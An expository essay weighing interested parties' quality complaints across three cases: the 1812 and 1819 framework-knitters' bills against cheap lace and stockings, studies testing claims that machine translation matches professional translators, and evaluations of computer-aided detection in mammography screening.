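Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in early 1812. The knitters then turned to petitioning, and a Commons committee began hearing them on 13 May. The first witness was Thomas Large, a framework knitter for seventeen years, who earned between half a guinea and 15 shillings a week. Luddite Bicentenary's *Parliamentary Select Committee on the Framework-knitters Petition commences* (2012) summarizes his evidence from the official minutes. Large said the trade had used 1,200 frames in 1807 and now used only 150. He blamed "fraudulent goods", mainly single-press lace. He said employers had agreed not to make it, but some had broken the agreement, sold it as the best lace available and made huge profits.

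Large had an obvious interest in the matter. Besides a ban on single-press lace, he wanted Parliament to regulate frame rents and limit how many frames people could hire out. He was also speaking partly outside his own work, since he made only silk stockings and gloves. But he conceded some points against his own case, accepting that the wartime blockade and the closing of American ports had hurt trade, and that limiting the number of frames would leave fewer people employed.

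He claimed that the lace lost its shape in the wash, which anyone could check, and that such lace had wrecked the trade. The second claim was much harder to establish because so much else had gone wrong. The United States had shut its ports to British ships in 1809, a speculative boom had collapsed, and two poor harvests had left people with less to spend on stockings and lace. Knowing a great deal about lace did not necessarily make a knitter a good judge of why people had stopped buying it.

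The committee's first report rested almost entirely on the workers' side. Hosiers from Nottingham and Leicester protested, and in July the committee heard them too. According to Luddite Bicentenary's *The Parliamentary Select Committee for the Framework-knitters Bill is reconvened* (2012), John Parker of Nottingham admitted that none of his goods met the bill's standards and said he could not sell goods that did. James Hooley denied that shoddy goods existed. He made cut-up gloves himself, could not keep up with demand, and saw no reason not to sell shoddy goods if people bought them.

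Luddite Bicentenary's *Second & final day of Hosiers submissions to the Select Committee* (2012) describes how the hosiers who appeared two days later made much the same argument. Thomas Nelson denied that anyone made fraudulent goods but admitted that the bill would prohibit his own. He had already given notice to all his workers who made pantaloons and breeches, in case it passed. John Nixon said that he would have to dismiss 40 or 50 people. John Coltman of Leicester, who depended on exports, said that cut-up stockings were selling abroad at 3 shillings a pair and that if English hosiers could not match the price, "we have no chance". The blog is openly on the knitters' side, so its paraphrases of the employers need some caution. But the threatened dismissals and the admissions about their own goods show that the hosiers had a financial stake in the question too.

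They changed the committee's mind. Its second report, reproduced in Luddite Bicentenary's *The second Parliamentary report into the Framework-knitters petitions is released* (2012), recommended dropping certain clauses about hosiery. It still accepted that workers suffered from various deductions from their pay, but doubted that legislation could cure this. It kept the quality rules for lace, hoping to encourage more people to buy lace by "ensuring its more serviceable and perfect quality". It called the bill something of an experiment and wanted it to lapse in early 1815 unless Parliament renewed it.

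### Were the goods worse, and did buyers know?

The debates did not separate the questions of whether the article was worse, whether sellers deceived buyers about it, and whether Parliament should ban it. A hosier who said that his lace sold well had not addressed whether it was worse. Even when a knitter showed that the lace lost its shape, Parliament still had to decide whether that justified a ban.

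Large was probably right that single-press lace was less durable. The committee could have tested this by washing two pieces of lace, but the summaries of his evidence and the hosiers' mention no such trial. Some support for him came from the employers, who had passed resolutions in 1808 and 1809 against making inferior and fraudulent wares, on the ground that these injured the trade. Hansard reports that an MP who opposed the bill brought up the resolutions during its third reading in the Commons. He wasn't sure that the employers had meant them, and he said the profits had been too great for them to keep their word. Because the employers had no reason to help Large, their admission is stronger evidence than another complaint from the knitters would have been. The committee also kept its lace rules after hearing the employers' side.

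Cut-up stockings are harder to judge because there are no figures for how long they or full-wrought stockings lasted. They were less carefully made by the standards of the craft, and nobody seems to have argued that they equaled full-wrought ones. But if a cut-up pair cost half as much and lasted two-thirds as long, many people would have been sensible to buy it.

When asked whether buyers were deceived, employers usually answered that the goods sold. Lace is easier to judge than a credence good, because the buyer learns its quality at the first wash. But if good and bad lace look alike in the shop, she can avoid bad lace next time only by giving up lace altogether, and honest makers lose her business too. Large's claim that bad lace had damaged the whole trade depended on something like this happening.

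Prices would help show whether buyers were misled. If single-press lace sold for much less than the double-looped kind, most buyers probably knew they were getting a cheaper grade. If it cost nearly as much, they had probably mistaken it for the better one. Large's talk of huge profits suggests the second, as does a Luddite poster that accused the Nottingham hosier Charles Lacy of making £15,000 from "fraudulent" lace of one thread and reducing 700 workers to poverty. But both accusations came from the injured side, and a hosier could also get rich by honestly selling a lot of cheap lace. The MP who opposed the bill agreed that it was wrong to dress up inferior lace and sell it to inexperienced buyers at the highest prices. He accepted that this sometimes happened, as in all trades, but was not convinced that the problem was serious.

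Deception was therefore plausible for lace, but the surviving arguments don't show how common it was. It seems less likely for Coltman's exports, since a merchant who paid 3 shillings a pair presumably knew the stockings were not the best in England.

### The case against a ban

The same MP made the fullest argument for leaving cheap goods alone. Durability costs money, he said, and people who don't need it lose by paying for it. His best example was cloth sold in Turkey, where he said every Turk who could afford new clothes bought them each year, whether or not the old ones had worn out. French makers supplied a thin, showy cloth that lasted the year and cost a third less than the English kind. In Cairo in June 1810, he had seen French cloth sell at a 30% profit even after travelling overland to Constantinople and then by sea to Egypt, while strong English cloth would not fetch what it had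 cost. A Yorkshire weaver might truthfully have called the French cloth worse, but it was the better purchase for a buyer who wanted a new coat every year.

He then asked what would happen if Parliament banned woollen cloth that cost less than 15 or 20 shillings a yard. Poor people who wore cloth at 5 or 10 shillings would be worse clothed, because they would not start buying the more expensive cloth, and fewer weavers would have work. He argued that a ban on single-press lace would likewise hurt many of the workers it was supposed to help, because people who could afford only that kind would stop wearing lace. Thousands of men, women and children made and embroidered it, and one firm alone kept 400 frames at work on such articles.

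He didn't trust Parliament to write the rules either. The workmen had drawn up the bill's schedules, and he said no member of the House understood them. Everyone who could define good lace had a stake in the definition. The bill would also have let angry workmen obtain warrants to search their employers' houses, perhaps over "a yard of fourpenny lace".

But in the same speech he also complained that the law punished workmen who combined to raise wages while leaving masters free to combine to lower them.

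His historical argument bears on how far to trust the knitters. By his account, the stocking trade was in distress in about 1664, and the workmen blamed inferior goods. The government granted them a charter with powers to search workshops and destroy bad work, but the rules did nothing useful and fell into disuse. The company later tried to revive them, and the Commons condemned them in 1753. Now trade was slack again, he said, and the workmen were once more blaming inferior goods while making no allowance for the loss of foreign markets. If knitters complain about quality in every slump, whatever the goods are like, another complaint is weak evidence that the goods are bad.

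That is a fair reason for caution, but makers may also cheapen their goods in a slump. The Marquis of Lansdowne, another opponent of regulation, later said that hosiers had introduced one cheap stocking because the market was depressed and knitters needed work. If makers produce worse goods in slumps, knitters would complain more at those times even if every complaint was justified.

The Commons passed the bill on 21 July, with few members present. Three days later the Lords rejected it in one afternoon. Luddite Bicentenary's *The Framework-knitters Bill is rejected by the House of Lords* (2012) reprints the speeches of four peers. All four condemned the bill's principle, though they praised its supporters' motives or did not question them. The Earl of Lauderdale objected to prohibiting an article in great demand at home and abroad on the "alleged ground" that it was not good. He asked what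 people in Nottingham would say if worsted and thread stockings were banned to make everybody wear silk. The Earl of Liverpool, the prime minister, said that trade prospered most when legislators meddled least, and that Britain owed its superiority in manufactures to machinery. Lord Holland said he had visited countries where such meddling had destroyed prosperous industries. Viscount Sidmouth hoped that nobody would attempt anything like it again.

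Lauderdale's comparison is a good argument against banning goods for being cheap. It doesn't deal with deception, because no one buys a worsted stocking thinking that it is silk. Liverpool's remark about machinery was less relevant, since the knitters made good and bad stockings on much the same frames. The peers may well have been right to refuse the ban, but they were voting on trade policy, so the bill's defeat is not evidence that the knitters were wrong about the quality of the lace.

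### Marking the goods instead

The MP who opposed the 1812 bill suggested preventing deception without a ban, by making manufacturers mark each kind of lace according to its texture and quality. He cited the Tewkesbury Act of George III's reign, which he thought had worked well. Parliament had passed it after sellers presented English two-thread cotton yarn as Indian four-thread yarn. Marks would help buyers find lace that would survive washing, while still letting them buy cheap lace for a single occasion.

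By his account, the workmen generally blamed the lack of such marks for the lace trade's bad name. But Large had asked the committee for a prohibition, which would have affected knitters differently. Marks would have helped them only to the extent that buyers were mistaking bad goods for good. If most buyers knew the difference and preferred the lower price, hosiers would have kept ordering the cheap kind, and piece rates would have stayed low. A knitter who cared only about fraud should therefore have accepted marks, while one who needed the better-paid work back had reason to hold out for a ban. Asking the knitters to choose between the two would have been an easy way to learn how much of their complaint was about quality.

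The idea of marking stockings came up again in 1819, when the knitters' supporters brought in another bill. It targeted the "web stocking", the cheap article that Lansdowne had in mind. According to Hansard, the radical MP Joseph Hume said the bill would put more than 3,000 people out of work. He said that if the better sort of hosiery needed encouragement, the law should fix a mark on that. This rule was lighter than the one suggested in 1812, because only the better stockings would need marking and the makers of cheap ones could carry on as before. Someone would still have had to decide which stockings qualified and punish false marks.

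Few of those who spoke in the Commons argued about the stockings themselves. John Smith disliked such laws but supported the bill as an experiment because the knitters were in such distress. Another member, Wilson, wanted to protect the reputation of British goods on the continent. The economist David Ricardo did not altogether agree with the principle and kept his remarks for later. Peter Moore contradicted Hume and said the bill would create work.

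In the Lords, as Hansard reports, Lansdowne called it preposterous to ban a cheap article to force people to buy a more expensive one, and said nothing in the evidence suggested that the ban would give the knitters better work. The Earl of Westmorland replied that this "spurious article" would ruin the whole manufacture if it stayed on sale. The Earl of Harrowby thought that on such reasoning Parliament might as well prohibit all cheap articles. The bill failed on 23 June by 27 votes to 25. Neither Lansdowne's objection nor Harrowby's would have applied to Hume's mark, which left the web stocking on sale.

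## Translation: flaws that professionals saw and other raters missed

Researchers in machine translation have a better method than the committee of 1806, which judged the gig mill from conflicting testimony. They can show raters a human and a machine translation of the same text and count which one the raters prefer. They did this several times after Microsoft announced in 2018 that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals did.

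*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined human parity as no statistically significant difference between raters' scores for human and machine translations. This standard is easier to meet when raters can't tell good translations from bad, because they will score both alike.

Microsoft's raters were bilingual crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. They saw one Chinese sentence at a time with one English translation, without the rest of the article, and moved a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. Microsoft dropped workers who failed to notice deliberately spoiled translations. Each version received at least 1,827 ratings. Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0 and a new human translation that Microsoft had commissioned averaged 68.5, a statistical tie. An older human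 translation, which came with the test set from the yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), averaged 62.1.

So the machine had tied with one human translation and clearly beaten another. Hassan and colleagues warned that the result might not hold for other languages or subjects, and that parity did not mean the translations were free of errors. They also released their data, which let other researchers test the claim.

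### New texts, new raters and more context

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, pointed out that half of the 2,001 test sentences were originally written in English. Translators working for WMT had translated them into Chinese, and Microsoft's system then translated them back. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, so these sentences were probably easier for the system to translate.

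In the new experiment, two professional translators and three bilingual researchers with no translation qualifications ranked human, Microsoft and Google translations of sentences from 49 articles. They read the sentences in order and could see the neighboring ones. The raters clearly ranked the human translation first when the text was originally written in Chinese. They ranked Microsoft's slightly above the human one when the original was in English, but that difference was not significant.

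For the Chinese articles, Toral and colleagues turned the rankings into scores on a common scale. The human translation scored 2.25 and Microsoft's 1.20 based on the professionals' rankings, compared with 1.32 and 0.94 based on the non-experts', a gap too small to be statistically significant. The professionals also agreed with each other more, with a kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.25, against 0.13 for the non-experts. Both values are low, and there were only two professionals. One of them was a native English speaker, whereas all the non-experts were native Chinese speakers, so part of the difference may come from language background rather than training.

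Toral and colleagues also reanalyzed Microsoft's ratings. When they kept only the sentences originally written in Chinese, the crowd workers had also scored the human translation significantly higher. The crowd workers had noticed some of the gap, but the choice of test sentences had hidden this.

In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) compared judgments of isolated sentences with judgments of whole articles. To isolate the effect of context, they used only professional translators and articles originally written in Chinese. Four translators saw the Chinese and chose the English version that expressed its meaning more adequately. Four others saw only the English and chose the better-written version. The table leaves out ties.

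| Question | Text shown | Chose the human version | Chose the machine's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is more adequate? | Single sentences | 86 | 103 |
| Which is more adequate? | Whole articles | 104 | 74 |
| Which is better English? | Single sentences | 106 | 66 |
| Which is better English? | Whole articles | 99 | 44 |

All the differences except the first are statistically significant. Hiring professionals was therefore not enough to overturn the claim about accuracy. They chose the machine translation slightly more often when they saw one sentence at a time, and preferred the human one only when they could read the whole article.

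One example is a six-sentence article about an app that the human translator called "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. The machine translated the name as "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who sees only the sentence with "WeChat Move" can't know that the app has a different name elsewhere. The usual test hid this inconsistency, and Microsoft's system was prone to such errors because it translated each sentence separately.

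### Marking errors instead of giving a score

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a form of error annotation that grew out of two European Union projects. Raters have to highlight each error, name its type and grade its severity, which they don't have to do when they just score a translation out of 100. The MQM score is the sum of the penalties for those errors.

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) adapted the scheme for a large study at Google, *Experts, Errors, and Context*. The main error types were accuracy, fluency, terminology, style and locale (such as the format of names and currencies). A major error added 5 points to the score, most minor errors 1, minor punctuation errors 0.1 and purely subjective objections 0, so lower scores were better. A segment (usually a sentence) too garbled to analyze received 25 points, the maximum.

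A headline from Toral's test articles can serve as an example. The English original was "An open, industrial loft in DTLA gets a cozy makeover", where DTLA is downtown Los Angeles. Working from a Chinese version, a human translator produced "A comfortable makeover was provided to the open factory building design of DTLA." Microsoft's system produced "DTLA's open-plan factory loft has undergone a comfortable makeover." A rater might mark them like this:

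| Version | Error | Type and severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | No mention of the loft | Accuracy (omission), major | 5 |
| Human | "building design" instead of an interior | Accuracy (mistranslation), major | 5 |
| Human | "makeover was provided" | Style (awkward), minor | 1 |
| Machine | "comfortable makeover" | Style (awkward), minor | 1 |

The human version scores 11 and the machine version scores 1. A rater who counted the missing loft and the "building design" as a single mistake would give the human version 6, so it helps to average several raters' scores. But anyone who reads both languages can judge which marks are fair.

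The weights suit news better than medicine. Freitag and colleagues left out the "critical" grade that many versions of MQM include, because what counts as critical often depends on how the text will be used. Under their weights, a medical leaflet that changed a weekly dose to a daily one would lose the same five points as a headline that left out the word "loft".

The study covered leading systems from WMT's 2020 contest, along with human translations. For each language pair, six professional translators marked errors with the whole document in view, and three of them rated each segment. From Chinese to English, the two human translations averaged 3.43 and 3.62 penalty points per segment, and the best machine system averaged 5.03. In the contest, crowd workers had scored one of those human translations below all eight machine systems.

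But the contest and the study differed in several ways. The crowd workers had compared each translation with an English reference translation instead of the Chinese original, and gave overall scores. Two other groups in the study, one of crowd workers and one of professionals, allow a cleaner comparison because both used the same scale from 0 to 6 and could see the same documents. The professionals gave the two human translations averages of 4.34 and 4.29, and the best machine 4.03. The crowd's averages all fell between 4.83 and 5.11, with a machine ranked first and one of the human translations seventh. The professionals scored every version lower and were better at telling them apart.

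The results from English to German were less one-sided, because the crowd workers put two ordinary human translations in the top two places. But linguists had prepared a third human version by rewording an existing translation as freely as they could. The contest's raters, a mix of researchers and translators, placed it last of ten, the crowd workers placed it fifth, and the professionals placed it third, ahead of every machine.

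Freitag and colleagues concluded that crowd workers favor literal translations, which are easier to rate. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) found the same tendency in German-to-English texts from 2022, where crowd workers marked down human translations that departed from the reference and favored literal machine ones. Raters like these miss some of the machine's mistakes and complain about good human work. Because they share the bias, adding more of them won't correct the ranking.

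### Where machines now match or beat human translators

The complaint that machines translate news worse than professionals was true of leading systems in 2018 and 2020, but it is no longer true in general. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reported human ratings for 16 language pairs, 15 of which included a human translation. The texts included news, social media posts, speech transcripts and fiction. For most pairs, raters marked errors and then gave a score out of 100. The human translation was in the top group for only six of the 15 pairs that had one.

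| Translation | Human | Best machine | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | Professional translators |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | Professional translators |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | Professional translators or linguists |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | Selected crowd workers |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | Professional translators or linguists |
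| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | Linguists, researchers and students |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | Linguists, researchers and students |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | Selected crowd workers |

Human translators also won in Japanese-to-Chinese translation and tied with two machines in English-to-Korean. Machines won in the remaining pairs, including those with Ukrainian, Serbian and the Indian language Bhojpuri. The size of a language doesn't explain the pattern, since the human translator won in Japanese and lost in Bhojpuri. In Maasai, an East African language, the best machine scored 9.8 and the human translation 9.6. Scores that low mean either that both translations were of little use or that the ratings were unreliable.

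GPT-4.1 translated 97% of the material as whole documents, so it should be less likely than earlier systems to make errors such as giving one app three names in six sentences.

The choice of raters may still matter. The human translation reached the top group in five of the six pairs that professional translators or linguists rated, but in only one, Egyptian Arabic, of the nine that mixed university teams and selected crowd workers rated. Professionals may have noticed flaws that the others missed, as in 2020. But the groups worked on different languages, and several agencies supplied the human translations, so the difference could instead reflect the quality of the translations each group rated.

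Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro still clearly beat the human translation when a researcher with experience of human translation re-rated 40 of the English-to-Serbian documents. The researcher had found the official ratings inconsistent. The first raters had overlooked nonexistent words and marked correct passages as errors. The new ratings brought the human translation level with some of the other leading machine systems.

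"Human" in these results means the work of agencies hired by WMT's sponsors. Kocmi and colleagues note that such translations don't necessarily go through the checks that a published book or a sworn translation would. Toral and colleagues suspected that the human version in Microsoft's 2018 test was also weak, produced either by an inexperienced translator or by someone who had poorly corrected a machine's draft. A machine that beats an agency's ordinary work may still fall short of a careful specialist, but ordinary agency work is what many clients would otherwise buy.

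Later work mostly supports this, with exceptions for specialized text. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that machines now surpass the human reference on accuracy, their main weakness in Freitag's study. It adds that rankings change with the method, because any single score favors some qualities over others. In *North Small Translate* (2026), the AI company Cohere describes a well-known test from 2024 as mostly "solved" and the 2026 one as significantly harder. Cohere was presenting its own translation model and used another company's model as the judge, so this is better evidence about the tests than about Cohere's model.

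FAU's *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (2026) found that models translating scientific texts from English to Turkish were well behind human experts in following expert terminology. The trade magazine tcworld (2026) describes an industry benchmark in which human input did better than corrected machine drafts on informational content that had to be factually accurate. The drug company's leaflet is closer to these texts than to news. None of the 2025 language pairs included Somali, so a Somali translator's complaint still needs to be tested separately.

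### Fiction

Fiction received the highest scores of any kind of text in the 2025 results. The best machine averaged 98.6 from English to Serbian and 98.3 from English to Chinese. These scores seem to suggest that literary translators have less reason to complain than anyone else.

The test was narrow. Its English fiction was two chapters of one amateur story from a fan-fiction site. The organizers had selected the news, speech and social media texts for difficulty, but not the story. The method also suits fiction badly. Kocmi and colleagues acknowledge that raters who look for errors can give a flat but correct translation nearly full marks, even if it loses the author's voice.

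An example from the translator Daniel Hahn, passed on by languagehat, shows what such a test can miss. In a French text he was translating, a character asks "T'es fatigué, toi?", which means "Are you tired?" The French also reveals a character's gender, and the informal "toi" marks a change between two people who had been speaking more formally. A rater would be unlikely to mark an error in "Are you tired?", but English readers won't notice that the relationship has changed.

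In the small sample rechecked for Serbian, the human and machine translations both contained exceptionally idiomatic passages, which the researcher highlighted along with the errors. These passages made up about 4% of the words in the human translation and about 3.5% in Gemini's. A lower-ranked system, GemTrans, reached almost 6% but made many grammatical mistakes.

In the University of Groningen research on the Vonnegut novel, the human version scored higher on creativity, which is closer to what literary translators mean by quality. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 26th Annual Conference* of the European Association for Machine Translation examined translations by four models from English into Dutch and found that the literary ones had a rich vocabulary but that the models' output was more uniform. A reader might notice that uniformity only after many books. Because the paper measured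 vocabulary and similarity rather than the quality of the translations, the literary complaint is still plausible but less well tested than the one about news.

### Whether the professionals' stake decided the result

The translators whose ratings did most to overturn Microsoft's claim had reason to want it overturned. The Microsoft researchers who made the claim also had a stake in the result. Läubli and colleagues stated that they assumed human translation was still better, and they designed their test to help raters see the difference.

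Still, self-interest alone doesn't explain the results well. Translators who only wanted the human version to win should have favored it on single sentences too, but they didn't when they judged accuracy. Both professionals in Toral's study ranked the human version of the loft headline below Microsoft's. In 2025, the professional translators and linguists who rated English-to-Chinese texts scored ten machine translation systems above the human translator.

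Blinding also limited the effect of any grudge. Freitag and colleagues hid which system had produced each version and randomized the order of the versions for each rater. But translators can find more clues to which version is the machine's in a whole article than in a single sentence, so a skeptic could argue that those who rated articles recognized the machine's work and were biased against it. In the case of the app with three names, though, the inconsistency that could identify the machine was also a flaw in the translation.

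Marked errors address more of the worry about bias because other people can check them, and accuracy errors are the easiest to check. In Freitag's study, accuracy errors alone put the human translations from Chinese to English ahead, with 2.52 and 2.66 penalty points per segment against 3.71 for the best machine. The professionals also penalized human translators more than machines for omitting or adding content. But marked errors protect against bias only if someone checks them, as the Serbian recheck showed.

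Freitag's team worked for Google, which makes translation software. The team concluded that machines were still far from matching human translators, which was not flattering to Google's own software but contradicted a competitor's claim.

The evidence from people who prefer AI translation is weaker. *Enterprise event pros favour AI translation over humans* (Tarre, 2026) reports that 66% of 205 organizers of multilingual events said AI gave better quality than human interpreters. Dimensional Research ran the survey, and Wordly, which sells AI translation, published it. The organizers were giving a general opinion, not comparing unlabeled samples, and an organizer who speaks only English can't judge Japanese captions.

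### When the complaint is about the job

A translator who objects to machine translation may be objecting to lower pay for correcting its output. The lower pay could also make the translation worse if she stops checking a draft once the fee no longer covers her time.

Microsoft's 2018 test included a version that a vendor had produced by correcting Google Translate's output. It averaged 67.3, compared with 68.5 for the human translation from scratch and 54.1 for uncorrected Google Translate, so post-editing had closed most of the gap. The remaining difference was statistically significant when the researchers combined three rounds of ratings, but not in the second round alone. The raters were crowd workers who saw single sentences, and they may well have missed faults that a professional with the whole article would have caught.

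A more recent result favors post-editing. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an automatic scoring method that ranked post-edited human translations first or second in every language pair where they appeared. Translations from scratch had an average rank of about 13. The two kinds of translation did not cover all the same languages, and no person rated them. The method may have recognized more polished work, or it may have been biased, and the paper leaves that question to human raters. Post-editors in 2026 may also have started from much better drafts than Google Translate produced in 2017.

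The quality of a corrected translation also depends on who corrects it. Toral and colleagues cite an earlier project in 11 languages where crowd workers rated machine output more generously than professional translators did and changed very little of it. An agency that replaces its translators with cheaper editors could therefore get worse texts from the same software, because the new editors would leave in mistakes they can't see.

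None of these comparisons varied the pay, so they can't show whether lower fees reduce quality. An agency could test this by giving the same translators similar drafts at two different rates and logging their hours. Other translators who didn't know the rates would then mark the remaining errors. More major errors in the cheaper texts would suggest that lower fees reduce quality. If the cheaper texts had no more errors but took as many hours, the translators' complaint about pay would be justified, but the client would have no reason to worry about the text.

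## Radiology: judgments checked against later diagnoses

Translation researchers mostly have to check one rater's verdict against another's. Researchers can test radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, more strictly by checking their judgments against later diagnoses. If a radiologist clears a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) and the woman is diagnosed with breast cancer eight months later, the diagnosis is evidence against that reading, whatever the radiologist stood to gain. By linking screening records to cancer registries, researchers can check hundreds of thousands of mammograms this way.

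### Counting what screening finds and misses

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the radiologist calls back for more tests. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologist clears. An interval cancer is a cancer that doctors diagnose between a clear mammogram and the next scheduled one.

Suppose that 10,000 women go for screening and that 60 of them have a cancer that doctors will diagnose before the next round is over. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98.5%, the count looks like this:

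| | Called back | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| No cancer | 149 | 9,791 | 9,940 |

The 12 women with cancer whom the radiologist cleared have interval cancers. Of the 197 women called back, 48 have cancer. Sensitivity here is the radiologist's detection rate, and the false-complaint rate is 1.5%, so a recall has a likelihood ratio of about 53. A recalled woman still has only a 24% chance of having cancer, because cancer is so rare among women at screening.

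A single accuracy figure would not show any of this. The radiologist in the table judges 98.4% of the women correctly, but someone who cleared every woman without looking would be correct for 99.4% and miss every cancer.

A cancer found between screenings, called an interval cancer, doesn't prove that the radiologist made a mistake, because the tumor may have become visible only after the mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the mammograms of 119 women in a Swiss program who later had interval cancers. They saw signs of cancer in 37 and nothing abnormal in the other 82.

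Checking radiologists' judgments against later diagnoses also gives them credit for finding tumors that would never have caused harm. Finding a very slow-growing tumor counts as a success, but missing one may never count as a failure, because the tumor may never cause symptoms that lead to a diagnosis. This matters most for ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which the abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts, because only some cases turn into invasive cancer.

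### The first computer aids

Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, and the radiologist decides whether they matter. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved one such system, R2 Technology's ImageChecker, on 26 June 1998, according to its *Premarket Approval (PMA)* database. In a public statement, the FDA (1998) explained that a laser scanned the film so that a computer could search it for signs of cancer. The radiologist first read the film as usual, then switched on the markers and looked again at the places they pointed to.

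In a later version, triangles marked calcifications (tiny deposits of calcium, sometimes an early sign of cancer) and asterisks marked masses. The *ImageChecker D v8.1–8.3 User Manual* told radiologists to base their interpretation only on the original images and not to depend on the marks. Used this way, CAD could draw attention to an overlooked spot, but radiologists were not supposed to dismiss a worrying spot because CAD had left it unmarked.

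In the manufacturer's own studies, CAD raised the number of cancers that radiologists found from about 80 in 100 to almost 88, but few practices used it until Congress required Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, to pay extra for it. Manufacturers had lobbied for the payment, which was $19.13 per mammogram in 2003, according to Health Imaging's *AIM*, a news report on a study of Medicare records. Between 2001 and 2003, the share of older women's screening mammograms that used CAD rose from 4.8% to 26.9%.

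Radiologists had some evidence for their enthusiasm. Timothy Freer, who directed a breast center in Texas, reported on 12,860 women whose mammograms a radiologist read first without CAD and then with it. The second reading raised the number of cancers found from 41 to 49 and the share of women called back from 6.5% to 7.7%. Oncology NEWS International's *Use of CAD Increases the Early Detection of Breast Cancer by 20%* quotes him telling a conference that no other new technology had raised detection so much at one time. But this design could hardly have shown any harm from CAD. If radiologists read less carefully the first time because they knew they would see CAD's marks, the study counted any cancers they missed and then found on the second reading as gains from CAD.

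### A divided profession

Joshua Fenton, a family physician and researcher in California, and his colleagues studied ordinary practice instead. They compared records from 43 facilities in three states, including seven facilities that adopted CAD between 1998 and 2002. *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* (Ridley, 2007) reports that specificity at those seven fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, which means about 300 more false alarms for every 10,000 women without cancer. It also reports that biopsies, in which doctors remove tissue for testing, rose by 19.7%. Sensitivity rose from 80% to 84%, but the difference could have been due to chance.

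Radiologists disagreed sharply about these results. Leonard Berlin, who chaired a radiology department in Illinois, thought the goal of using computers to eliminate most errors by radiologists might be "in fact unreachable". Tommy Cupples, a radiologist who researched CAD, objected that Fenton hadn't measured whether CAD found cancers while they were smaller. Stephen Feig pointed out that CAD had increased the detection of DCIS and said that most such cases would become invasive. Stamatia Destounis said the radiologists who used CAD in the study were less experienced and still learning how to respond to the marks. Gerald Kolb, an executive at a women's health company, said every physician he had spoken to remembered a case or two in which CAD had caught a cancer.

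Carl D'Orsi, a radiologist who co-wrote the study, blamed the drop in accuracy on the many false marks. His criticism deserved particular weight because he was a paid adviser to R2 and owned shares in it.

Fenton's team tested Cupples's objection using 1.6 million mammograms from 90 facilities in seven states. Of those facilities, 25 had adopted CAD. If CAD had been catching cancers earlier, invasive tumors should have been smaller after facilities adopted it. According to *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* (Yee, 2011), their average size was 18.6 mm before adoption and 19.4 mm after, a difference that could be due to chance. The false-positive rate typically rose from 8% to 9%.

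CAD's supporters then pointed out that the data ended in 2006. Michael Linver, a radiologist in New Mexico, found it "hard to believe" that current CAD didn't help the average radiologist. Wendie Berg of the University of Pittsburgh called the study a "warning bell" and wondered whether radiologists had become complacent about subtle masses, which CAD marked less reliably than calcifications. Yee quotes both in *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study*.

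Other studies supported CAD. Matthew Gromet, a radiologist in North Carolina, reviewed 231,221 mammograms and found that CAD improved a single reader's sensitivity with only a small increase in recalls. He argued that most American practices could not afford a second radiologist, and he said in AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* that CAD seemed to offer patients a comparable benefit. A randomized trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, also concluded in 2008 that one reader with CAD could be an alternative to two readers. Fenton attributed the conflicting results to radiologists following the instructions more strictly in a trial than in busy daily practice.

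### Half a million mammograms with CAD

The radiologist Constance Lehman and her colleagues published what was then the largest study of CAD, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (2015). It covered 625,625 examinations of 323,973 women between 2003 and 2009, read by 271 radiologists at 66 US facilities. The team used tumor registries to identify the 3,159 women who were diagnosed with breast cancer within a year. All the mammograms were digital, which addressed the complaint that Fenton's results came from old film equipment.

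| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 495,818 | 129,807 |
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Sensitivity among the 107 radiologists who worked both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |

For the whole group, CAD made no significant difference to sensitivity, specificity or the number of cancers found, though radiologists who used it found more DCIS. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD didn't change the results, so inexperience with CAD can't explain them.

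The last row of the table compares the same radiologists with and without CAD, which removes differences in skill between users and non-users. With CAD, they missed about six more cancers in every hundred. Their odds of catching a given cancer were 0.53 times as high as without it (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). The interval only just excludes 1, the value for no difference. Facilities might also have used CAD more for women whose mammograms were hard to read. Lehman and her colleagues advised caution about this result, and their published conclusion claimed only that CAD did not improve accuracy.

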